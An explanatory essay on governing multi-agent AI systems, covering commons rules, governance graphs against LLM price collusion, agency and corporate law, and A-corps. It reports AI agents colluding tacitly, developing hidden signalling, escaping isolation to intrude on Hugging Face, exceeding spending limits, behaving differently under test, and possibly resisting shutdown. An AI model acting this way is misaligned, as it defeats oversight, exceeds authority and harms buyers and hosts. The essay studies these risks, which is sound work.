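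Agreements between pairs of agents also fail when many agents use the same resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share credits for an online service from a pool that refills once a day. Each agent does best by using the service freely, so the pool runs out early and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. If two of 50 agents agree to use less, most of what they save goes to the other 48. Someone has to set a limit for all 50 and change it when the work changes.

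### Rules that software can run

Researchers were writing common rules for software agents long before language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) revisits the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. Under these laws, a designer bans the actions that lead to bad collective outcomes and otherwise leaves the agents free.

Electronic institutions added roles and procedures. An electronic institution is a machine-readable description of who may take part, which roles they can hold and which messages each role may send at each stage. For example, a translation marketplace might let only buyers open a request for quotes, let suppliers answer until the deadline, and let nobody change a quote afterwards. A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) mentions two tools from the early 2000s, ISLANDER and AMELI. Designers specified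 the roles and rules in ISLANDER, and AMELI ran the institution by relaying the agents' messages and applying sanctions. The rules did not depend on how an agent worked inside, so the approach can also apply to language models.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, explains this research's distinction between regimentation and enforcement, which still matters. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, as when software rejects a late quote, while enforcement detects and punishes violations. Price-fixing calls for enforcement because $10 is a legal price, so software can't just reject it. Enforcement depends on detection, which was already a limiting problem in the older research because a monitor can observe only part of an open system.

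### What Ostrom found

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can use rules about membership, monitoring, sanctions and settling disputes to avoid exhausting shared resources such as fish, timber and irrigation water. The sanctions that work tend to be graduated, with a light penalty for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated offences. For the pool of credits, this might mean a list of agents allowed to use it, a log of their use, a daily quota, and someone to hear complaints about errors in the log. An agent that exceeds its quota would first get a warning, then get slower service, and eventually lose access.

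Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules, such as a quota of 20 credits per agent, govern daily use. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the quota and how. Constitutional rules determine who may make those collective choices.

Ghoroghi argues that a rule should be hard to change if the worst harm that the people present could do by changing it exceeds the worst harm of being stuck with it. Imagine that 20 suppliers on the marketplace vote 20 to 0 for a minimum price of $10. The vote is unanimous only because the buyers weren't asked. Suppliers therefore shouldn't be able to amend a ban on minimum prices on their own, but the format of a quote can stay easy to change.

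A simulated fishery gives some support for applying Ostrom's ideas to language models. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy agent made cooperation collapse despite social pressure from the other agents, and the fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds. The researchers then added a rule under which a majority vote immediately returned an offender's catch to the pool. Results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four families of models, though with only eight random seeds.

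### Authority, monitoring and correction

Ostrom's communities consisted of people who knew one another and expected to stay. Törnberg's seven principles, published in November 2026, adapt her work and other social science to AI agents:

- Agents that benefit from a shared resource contribute to it.
- Authority is accountable and open to challenge.
- Different bodies perform functions that need different standards or create conflicts of interest.
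- Agents that judge something do so independently.
- Institutions reward criticism and correct errors.
- Humans set the goals, and agents have some freedom in how they pursue them.
- Institutions learn from experience and revise their rules.

Törnberg's main example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents. An editor would keep its position only while its decisions held up, and it would record its reasons so that an independent body could hear appeals. But if editors are judged by how well they agree with established editors, the journal will promote conformists, and an appeal to a second agent with the same biases achieves little.

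Several of the principles involve monitoring. Reviewers would come from different operators and submit their assessments before seeing anyone else's. Other agents would review the reviews, since an agent that has to review papers to publish its own may otherwise do the minimum.

Törnberg treats publication as provisional and wants each correction linked to later work that relied on the mistake. A translation marketplace could do the same with its glossary by notifying every supplier that has used a term later found to be wrong. The agents in the AI Village, which spent four days looking for a contact list that never existed, had no such procedure.

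Törnberg operates MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that applies five of the principles. It illustrates how one could build such an institution, but there are no results yet on whether its rules improve anything.

### Governance graphs

A governance graph turns rules like these into something a program can execute. Pierucci and colleagues define it as a set of states *Q*, a set of permitted transitions *E*, and a function δ that takes an agent's current state and an observed signal and gives its next state. For example, δ(warning, prices still matched) = fined. The version in the market experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looks roughly like this:

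| State | Consequence for the firm | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Not needed |
| Warning | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Good conduct earns credits that reduce the fine |
| Suspended | Can't sell for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A fined firm also passes through a short rehabilitation state before it returns to full standing. A detector called the Oracle compares public data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when it finds a suspicious pattern. A second program, the Controller, then moves the firm to another state, but only if the published rules include that transition. Both programs are ordinary code, so nobody can persuade them to waive a fine. A log records every step.

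Pierucci and colleagues also borrow Crawford and Ostrom's division of a rule into parts. In "suppliers must set prices independently, or else they pay a fine", the last clause makes the sentence a rule. Without that clause, it is only a norm, which works if agents already care about it. An instruction in an agent's prompt is a norm in this sense.

They also argue that checking institutions is easier than checking agents. Among 200 agents there are 19,900 pairs that might interact badly, whereas one graph can govern all 200 and needs checking only once. This is too optimistic, because the designers would have to check the graph again if a fine no longer outweighed the gain from collusion, or if a new kind of agent caused harm that no signal in the graph detects.

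### A price-fixing case

Return to the two legal-translation suppliers. A page costs each of them $6. At $8 a page, each sells 1,000 pages a week and makes $2,000. At $10, buyers order less, so each sells 900 pages but makes $3,600. With the fines from the table, a case might go like this:

1. Each agent learns that the other matches every price cut and usually follows a price rise. Both settle at $10 without exchanging a message.
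2. The detector finds that the two prices have moved together and then barely differed for several weeks. Both suppliers receive a warning, which costs them nothing, and stay at $10.
3. The pattern continues, so each pays a 35% fine, or $1,260. That leaves $2,340, which is still more than the $2,000 from competing.
4. The fine rises to 75%, or $2,700, and leaves only $900. Competing now pays better, and one agent cuts its price to $8.
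5. After two clean weeks, that supplier earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level. Further good conduct restores its standing.

The first fine does not deter collusion here, even though detection is certain. By the same calculation as for stakes, the 75% fine deters collusion only if the chance of a fine exceeds about 59% ($1,600 of extra profit divided by $2,700).

The detector can also be wrong. If both suppliers use the same translation software and its price goes up, both will raise their own prices without colluding. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, in *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), write that the open problems include attributing collusion to particular agents and telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Suppliers who adopt a common glossary, for example, are coordinating in a way that benefits buyers. They also consider a remedy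 used against human cartels, leniency for those who report one. A supplier could, for instance, avoid a fine by handing over its own agent's records, which might show either that the agent colluded or that the price rise was innocent.

### The market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their graph on a different form of collusion, in which firms divide a market. Two firms each make two products and choose how much of each to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition.

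The set-up comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. Each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold, and each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. When each firm has the lower cost for a different product and they compete, both sell both products at about $63 and make about $1,444 each per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each makes $1,800. Agents running on older OpenAI models divided the products this way in all ten reported runs with such costs, without communicating with each other.

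In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, making six pairings. All agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three regimes: no rules, a ban in the prompt on collusion and market division, and the governance graph with its notices and fines. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms specialised and dominated a product compared with competitive play. With the 2024 numbers, a competing firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product, and a share above about 84% counts as severe collusion.

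| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph reduced the average rating in all six pairings. The written ban barely helped, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Threats alone were not enough under the graph either, since firms received at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. They received 427 fines, or nearly five per run, so they seem to have learnt from paying them.

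The result is strong evidence that consequences can change what these models do in this game, but weaker evidence that customers would be better off. The detector penalised specialisation and concentration, and the researchers used the same measures to judge success, so a firm could improve its rating by making some of both products without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for part of that drop.

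The graph and the written ban also differed in more than the fines. Firms under the graph received a status report every round advising them to diversify, whereas firms under the written ban got the same text throughout. A fourth regime with the reports but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

### Other evidence that agents collude

*A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes three ways to collude: adapting to each other's behaviour, forming a cartel in plain language, and hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The market experiments above concern the first. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and others that found risks of coordination in auctions. They also cite a 2026 paper by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit shopping agents' biases, without any agreement.

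On hidden messages, Reid and colleagues cite work by Buscemi and others in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated games developed the kind of signalling that secret collusion would need, though this does not show that they formed a secret cartel. A marketplace operator can watch for open cartels by reading the agents' messages and reasoning, but Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid flagged behaviour, because this can teach them to collude in less visible ways.

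Behavior that resembles collusion isn't always strategic. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin (2023), who found that simpler pricing programs may set high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives. Buyers pay the same price either way, but the remedy may differ, since such a program might need more experimentation rather than a fine.

The clearest case outside a simulated market involved about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that organised themselves in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated during cybersecurity tests, but Törnberg recounts that they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. A population of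 agents can therefore develop informal rules that work against the official ones, and a designer who watches only the official channels will miss them.

### Who guards the rule-makers

A marketplace operator that writes the rules, looks for violations and keeps the fines has a reason to find violations because, like the outsider in Holmstrom's theory of teams, it profits when others fail.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a separation of powers modelled on the state. A legislative branch sets the task and its limits, an executive branch does the work, and a judicial branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. In the translation job, the supplier's agent would translate the pages but could no longer interpret its own instructions or approve its own work. Ruan illustrates the design with a worked example of cross-border payments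 but did not test it on a running system. Ruan's foundation has a financial interest in the design's adoption because it promotes a blockchain token that the design relies on.

*Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (2025) compared centralised, distributed and hybrid arrangements. Distributed control made the agents' reasoning easier to follow, but extra checks and retries slowed the system down. The centralised and hybrid versions produced answers of similar quality to each other and ran much more efficiently than the distributed one. This favours a single operator when one company owns all the agents, but it is less relevant to a marketplace, where the main worry is that the operator will abuse its position.

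The governance graph separates powers to a modest degree, because the Controller can reject the other programs' requests. In the market experiment, it rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. But one team wrote the rules, the detector and the penalties, and that team leaves the question of who may safely change them to future research.

Ghoroghi raises the same problem for software that blocks agents' commands in a building. Someone has to audit that software, publish its error rate and compensate people when it wrongly blocks or permits something. Adding another auditor doesn't solve the problem, because that auditor needs auditing too. Giving powers to parties with opposed interests seems more useful. Buyers and suppliers could each appoint half of an appeals panel, and the fines could go to overcharged buyers instead of the operator.

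Even a fair procedure does not settle what purpose the rules should serve. Törnberg wants humans to decide that purpose and to answer to the people affected. Experiments can show whether agents pursue their assigned goals, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

### What shared rules provide, and what open environments lose

Reid and colleagues divide the controls for federated systems into three layers: those that each organisation applies to its own agents, those in the agreement between the organisations, and those in the infrastructure they share.

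One of their examples shows how the layers work together. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer could have programmed the agent to ask for confirmation first. The marketplace could have imposed a cooling-off period, during which the buyer could cancel, and the agreement could have named an arbitrator.

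Much of this disappears in an open environment, where agents meet without common rules:

| Problem | Control under shared rules | In an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents understand "delivery" differently | The agreement defines terms, and software enforces message formats | Works only among parties that choose the same standard |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Shared identities and a tamper-evident log | Nobody can require either |
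| Agents use up a shared resource | Quotas or prices, with automatic slowdowns | Nobody can impose a quota |
| Agents raise prices together | Members must share monitoring data, and the platform can suspend them | No platform sits between the agents |
| Agents all react at once and destabilise a market | Delays and automatic pauses | No single operator can stop the spread |
| Nobody can test the whole system | Compulsory joint tests | Each owner tests against imitation counterparties |

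Measures that an owner can take alone, such as capping its agent's spending, protect only that owner. Controls against collusion protect buyers, but the owners of colluding agents benefit from not having them. Voluntary standards are therefore least likely to work against the harms that pairwise agreements do not cover, so competition law or some other outside authority has to deal with those harms.

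Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, tries to measure how much governance infrastructure is missing around OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework. Ruan derives 64 functions from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and finds that at most 19% had a publicly documented counterpart, and that none of the existing pieces coordinated with the others. A different checklist would give a different percentage, but the finding fits Reid and colleagues' view that this infrastructure is immature.

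Researchers also disagree about secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want the entire graph to be public so that anyone can inspect it. Reid and colleagues want to hide the thresholds that trigger automatic slowdowns, because agents would otherwise stay just below them. The market experiment doesn't settle this, because the notices shown to firms listed the kinds of behaviour under observation but not the exact thresholds. It is unclear how well the graph would work against agents that knew them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and penalties, let an independent auditor see the thresholds, and change them from time to time.

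### Agents that can be copied

Human institutions usually count people, which is hard to do with agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced them to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 90 agents each. If the simulated fishery had allowed this, the greedy agent could have created enough copies to win every vote, then kept its own catch and confiscated everyone else's. Voting works only if each owner gets one vote, which requires identity binding.

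Graduated sanctions have a similar weakness because they depend on a record of past offences. A supplier facing a 75% fine could close its account and return with a new agent, which would start with a warning. The firms in the market experiment couldn't do this because the same two played every round. As with reputation, attaching the record to the operator instead of the agent makes sanctions harder to escape. Taking back the gain immediately, as in the fishery, also helps because it works even if the agent is later replaced.

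Ostrom's communities also benefited from people's tendency to follow rules out of guilt or concern for what their neighbours think, even when nobody is checking. Pierucci and colleagues assume that AI systems may lack any reliable equivalent and therefore rely on formal sanctions alone. This assumption is cautious, since some agents refuse improper work without any threat of punishment. But if it is right, agents need better monitoring than people do, because nothing restrains them where violations can't be detected.

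### How much comes from simulations

The case for governance graphs rests mainly on one simulated market with two firms, public data and a competitive outcome that the researchers could calculate exactly. A real marketplace has hundreds of suppliers who enter, leave, talk to each other and keep their costs secret. The researchers also used pilot runs to choose the fines and thresholds for this particular game, and although they used new runs for the final comparison, those were in the same kind of market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want tests with three or more firms and open communication, and warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

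Simulations of agents have an advantage over simulations of people because they can use the same agents a company would deploy. Agents are also easier to study because they can be copied, although copying makes them harder to punish. Törnberg proposes giving identical populations of agents the same tasks under different rules, which nobody could do with human communities.

The results will still mislead if agents behave differently when they recognise a test. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by telling an agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that it is in real use, while keeping everything else the same. A marketplace could also run a governance graph on its real prices for a few months without fining anyone. If people then reviewed the cases it opened, the operator would learn how many innocent suppliers would have been punished.

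## What the law of firms offers agents, and where it falls short

A translation company may have 200 employees, but it signs contracts, owns property and pays damages as one party, so a customer who receives a bad translation doesn't have to find out which employee produced it. Lawyers have spent centuries working out when an employee's act counts as the company's act, who pays when an employee does harm, and how owners can control managers who know more than they do. Groups of AI agents raise the same questions, and software can't settle all of them. For example, an escrow program can pay out only the money somebody deposited, while a court can order a company to pay from its other assets.

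### Agents in software and agents in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the leading summary of American agency law, only individuals, organisations and governments can be agents or principals. Deborah DeMott, who drafted it, therefore regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer makes and a user deploys. Mik (2026) agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and adds that the tool's complexity and independence make no legal difference.

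The best-known ruling so far fits this view. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, although the airline had no such policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) recounts that the tribunal also held that customers needn't check one part of a company's website against another. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but American regulators lean the same way. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

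### Authority, loyalty and subagents

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law as a collection of tested answers to problems that human and AI agents share. He doesn't apply it to AI agents directly.

One such problem is authority. An agent has actual authority to do what it can reasonably infer the principal wants. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Suppose the supplier presents its AI agent as able to make contracts, but has privately told it never to pay a subcontractor more than $3,000. The agent offers $3,600 and the subcontractor accepts. If a human employee had made the offer, the supplier would normally owe $3,600, because the subcontractor couldn't have known about the private limit. A court that regards the agent as a tool would probably reach the same result more directly, by treating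 the offer as the supplier's own. A signed credential showing the $3,000 limit would change the outcome, because the subcontractor could have read it.

Even a clear limit leaves an agent much to interpret. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which products to sell, to whom or by what means. A human agent must interpret such an order as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. Kolt suggests building AI agents that are uncertain about their principals' goals and therefore ask more often, though every question takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

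A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, and may not secretly profit from the principal's deal, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else. Even if an AI agent has no interests of its own, it can fail this standard, for instance if its developer trains new models on the buyer's confidential pages. The same developer may also run the agents on both sides of a negotiation. A human who represented both sides would need their informed consent. Kolt considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user.

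The rules on subagents fit AI agents well. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. The appointing agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. This responsibility resembles the liability firebreak that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Asking for consent every time an agent starts a copy of itself would be pointless, but an agent could easily ask before it brings in another company.

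### When agents make contracts

Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to the principal's assent, so courts don't have to decide whether software can intend anything. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. But its drafters finished it in 1999, when such programs followed fixed rules, and it doesn't settle whether a user who asked an agent to "find a translator" also agreed to a five-year exclusive contract.

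In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had no right to reverse deals that trading programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program. This test works less well for a language-model agent that invents a bargaining tactic its developer never considered than for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way.

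Contract law's main advantage over code is that courts can fill gaps. When a contract doesn't cover a case, they draw on trade custom, the parties' past dealings and what reasonable people would have expected. If the subcontractor misses its deadline because the file server was down, a smart contract takes its stake anyway. A court could find an unwritten term that the subcontractor must have access to the pages. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to a contract with gaps, and argues that human contracts work because outside norms and institutions fill those gaps. But a lawsuit can take years and cost far more than a $3,000 job.

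Courts may also refuse to enforce the large stakes that deterrence sometimes requires. In the United States, the damages a contract sets for breach generally have to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and courts reject larger sums as penalties. If only 10% of skipped revisions are discovered, deterring the subcontractor requires a stake of more than $12,000 on a $3,000 job. A judge could well call that a penalty. This is another reason to prefer better detection to larger stakes.

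### Who pays for the 400 bad pages

Suppose the buyer has paid the full $10,000, discovers that the subcontractor's 400 pages are useless, and pays another translator $5,000 to replace them in a hurry. The supplier is usually an independent business, not the buyer's legal agent, so it owes the buyer what the contract promises but no special loyalty. It can generally use a subcontractor unless the contract forbids this or the job depends on a particular person's skill. It remains responsible for the result whether or not it was allowed to subcontract.

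| Claim | Likely amount | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer against supplier | $5,000 | A clause that limits the supplier's liability |
| Supplier against subcontractor | $5,000 | The subcontractor may not have the money |
| Buyer against subcontractor | Usually nothing | The two have no contract with each other |
| Anyone against an AI agent | Nothing | Software can't owe a debt |

The supplier can claim $5,000 even though it paid only $3,000, because damages for breach are meant to put it in the position it would have been in had the contract been properly performed. The supplier would have to show that the subcontractor could have foreseen this type of loss. Neither the buyer nor the supplier has to prove which AI agent made the mistake.

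If the subcontractor's agent also signed a false statement that a person had revised every page, the subcontractor is responsible for that statement, much as Air Canada was for its own case. Fraud is harder to prove, because it normally requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If no employee knew, a court would have to decide what the company knew through its software, and Kolt notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". The supplier would do better to sue for breach or carelessness, because neither claim depends on what the agent knew.

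If the subcontractor is a company with $500 in the bank, the supplier can recover at most $500 of the $5,000 it is owed. Limited liability protects the company's owners, who ordinarily lose only what they invested. Courts can set this protection aside ("piercing the corporate veil"), for example when owners mix the company's money with their own or use the company for fraud.

Limited liability encourages investment but weakens deterrence. Suppose a company with assets of $20,000 has an AI agent with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, so a $5,000 safety measure that removes the risk is worth buying for society. But the company can lose no more than $20,000, so its expected loss is $200 and it has little financial reason to buy the measure. Because agents need few staff and little equipment, a single owner can put risky agents into many small companies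 at low cost. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged more for agents without the safety measure.

### Incentives, directors and auditors

Firms use bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal to control employees. Kolt doubts that these tools work on AI agents. Bonuses and fines address motivation, but an AI agent often fails because it can't do the job. Building agents that value their own money would create the conflict of interest that loyalty rules exist to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

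Human supervision has a different problem. Companies use AI agents to work faster and more cheaply than people can, and having people supervise the agents could reduce those gains. Kolt sees promise in AI monitors but warns that people may come to trust them too much.

Corporate law also gives directors a duty of oversight. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting serious problems to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders could sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak because, according to their complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the board of a company whose agents sign most of its contracts should at least know which agents it has and receive reports of serious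 failures. That is harder when staff use agents without permission. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that this happens in most organisations and argue that directors ought to know about it.

Delaware directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, such as by making no effort to monitor a central risk. They aren't liable just because their monitoring system works badly. They also owe the duty to the company, so the translation buyer can't enforce it against the supplier's board.

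Auditors could examine AI agents more thoroughly than employees because, as Kolt points out, agents can record their actions automatically and researchers can run experiments on them. An auditor could give a copy of a supplier's agent 500 past jobs and count how often it skips a promised revision, whereas a company can't repeat last year with the same staff. The auditor would need access to the exact model, instructions and tools, details that developers often withhold even from outside experts.

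### When agents settle on the same price

American competition law treats a firm as a single actor too. Under the Supreme Court's *Copperweld* decision (1984), a company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't be held liable for conspiring with each other. So one supplier's 50 agents can agree on prices among themselves, but two competing suppliers can't.

People who agree to fix prices are not excused because software carries out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to price-fixing after he and his competitors used pricing software to carry out their agreement. Competitors can also run a legal risk by sharing one pricing service. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used competing landlords' private data to help them align their rents.

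The largest gap concerns parallel conduct. American and European law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but a firm may generally watch its rivals' public prices and independently match them. In the earlier example, the agents of two legal-translation suppliers settle on $10 a page instead of the competitive $8. If each agent only reacts to the other's published prices, there is probably no agreement to prosecute, even though buyers overpay by $3,600 a week on 1,800 pages.

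A ban on parallel pricing would also catch innocent price rises, so regulating the software seems better. For example, regulators could require large sellers to keep their pricing agents' instructions and logs and to test the agents against copies of themselves. If the agents did exchange messages about prices, a court could attribute any deal to their owners, as it would an ordinary contract. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would normally have to prove what some person intended.

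### A company that AI systems run

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is the company with human owners and AI managers that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose. It would own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. If the supplier were an A-corp, it might work like this:

1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose their names and put in money. The public registry records its public key.
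2. An AI manager receives the private key. Anything it signs counts as the A-corp's act.
3. The manager gives other AI systems limited digital certificates. One may read the glossary, and another may spend up to $3,000 on a subcontractor.
4. The subcontractor's agent checks the certificate against the registry. An offer of $3,600 would fail the check.

Disputes about apparent authority would be rare, because anyone could look up an agent's limits. Only a validly signed promise binds the A-corp, and it does so even if the AI system that signed it was working against the manager. Arbel and colleagues accept that a manager who gives broad powers to the wrong system has no legal remedy.

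The registry would link every act to human owners. Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to behave as one actor with stable goals, so that penalties can influence it. They argue that scarce resources will bring this about. Whatever an AI system's goal, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. A manager will therefore share control only with systems that have the same goals. In one of their examples, a copy of Claude holds the key and has orders to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, with orders to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first copy might let the second compare taxi fares but not buy tickets. Managers will sometimes misjudge other systems, but A-corps with conflicting goals will waste their money and fail, so the ones that survive over time should mostly be coherent. Arbel and colleagues point out that human firms work in much the same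 way, since founders share a vision but the clerks they hire don't need to.

This argument has an important gap, because an A-corp can be coherent and still harmful. Competition removes companies that waste money, but not companies that profit from harm nobody detects. It also works by making companies fail, and a bankrupt A-corp can't compensate its victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, so the $20,000 problem described above would remain. The AI managers' incentives also depend on the owners. Arbel and colleagues concede that owners who dislike what the managers want could pay themselves all the money and close the company. They suggest that owners might instead let useful AI managers spend some of the money as a kind of salary.

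They reply to several other objections:

- **The argument treats AI systems as people.** They respond that it needs no feelings or fears, only systems that behave as if they pursue goals.
- **An AI system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop.** They answer that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Other A-corps that benefit from a stable legal order would also have reason to resist it.
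- **AI systems could end up controlling much of the economy.** They expect this pressure with or without A-corps, and note that governments could tax A-corps, redistribute the money or ban them from critical sectors.
- **Criminals would use them.** Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms for this reason. Arbel and colleagues reply that disclosed owners and signed records would make crime easier to trace.

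The last reply works only if criminals register. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act in public, and to make businesses check their certificates. Voluntary use would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who never chose to deal with it. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, so the legal step is smaller than it may seem. The public registry looks like the most useful part of the proposal, and it would work even if the prediction about coherent goals is wrong.

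### Leaving all liability with people

A simpler approach creates no new legal actor and holds people and ordinary companies liable for everything their agents do. This preserves existing law and prevents anyone from shifting blame to a machine.

When an AI agent causes harm, it is hard to decide whom to hold liable, and for what, because the harm may involve a developer, a company that deployed the agent and a user. Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that copying this rule would reward companies for supervising their AI agents less. He would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. He also considers liability for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, a rule that already applies to employers.

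Even careful companies will cause accidents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. The alternative is strict liability, under which the company pays even if it did nothing wrong. Blycha and colleagues warn that this could discourage companies from using agents at all if they can't practically manage or insure the risk. Their concern is a good reason to develop insurance, but a weak reason to leave the loss with an injured stranger who had no say in whether to use the agent.

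Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that ordinary software engineering can also solve some of these problems, in some respects better than legal discipline of a human agent would. For instance, a spending limit that software enforces is more reliable than a lawsuit after the money is spent.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting legal duties on AI agents themselves and requiring developers to design agents that obey them. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law. The paper argues that current AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to turn each law into code, which earlier writers often assumed was necessary. It adds that future agents could even consult a lawyer about hard cases.

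They present the idea as a complement to human liability, mainly for high-stakes uses. Their strongest case is government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but a government staffed by obedient AI "henchmen" would lose that safeguard. Their central legal idea is that an agent could have duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this idea and finds a partial precedent in Spanish entities that lack legal personality.

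Building commercial agents to follow the law helps most with clear prohibitions. For example, such an agent should refuse to sign a false statement that a person revised the pages. This approach would be less useful against an ordinary breach of contract, which is usually not a crime, or parallel pricing, which is usually legal. Developers would also have to show that agents obey the law when nobody is testing them, and decide which country's law applies when the buyer, supplier and subcontractor are in different countries.

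### Joining legal terms to agent protocols

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in response to a limitation of MCP and A2A, the protocols that agents use to reach tools and one another. Together with login systems, these protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, whether that person validly granted the authority, or who owns what it produces.

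Under the proposal, each AI system and data set would be listed in an independent registry and linked to at least one legal person. Each would also have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate. When the supplier's agent tries to hire a subcontractor, software would check that action against the instrument before it takes effect. Some clauses would be fixed tests, such as a $3,000 limit, while others, such as a duty to protect confidential material, would need interpretation. The instrument could also refer to the laws in force at the time, and withdrawing it would end the agent's authority.

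The Legal Context Protocol records which terms two agents accepted. This architecture would go further by testing each action against those terms as the agents work. Unlike the A-corp, it treats an AI system as a registered object with an owner, so it needs no new kind of company. It also doesn't depend on agents being disposed to obey the law, because the check happens outside them.

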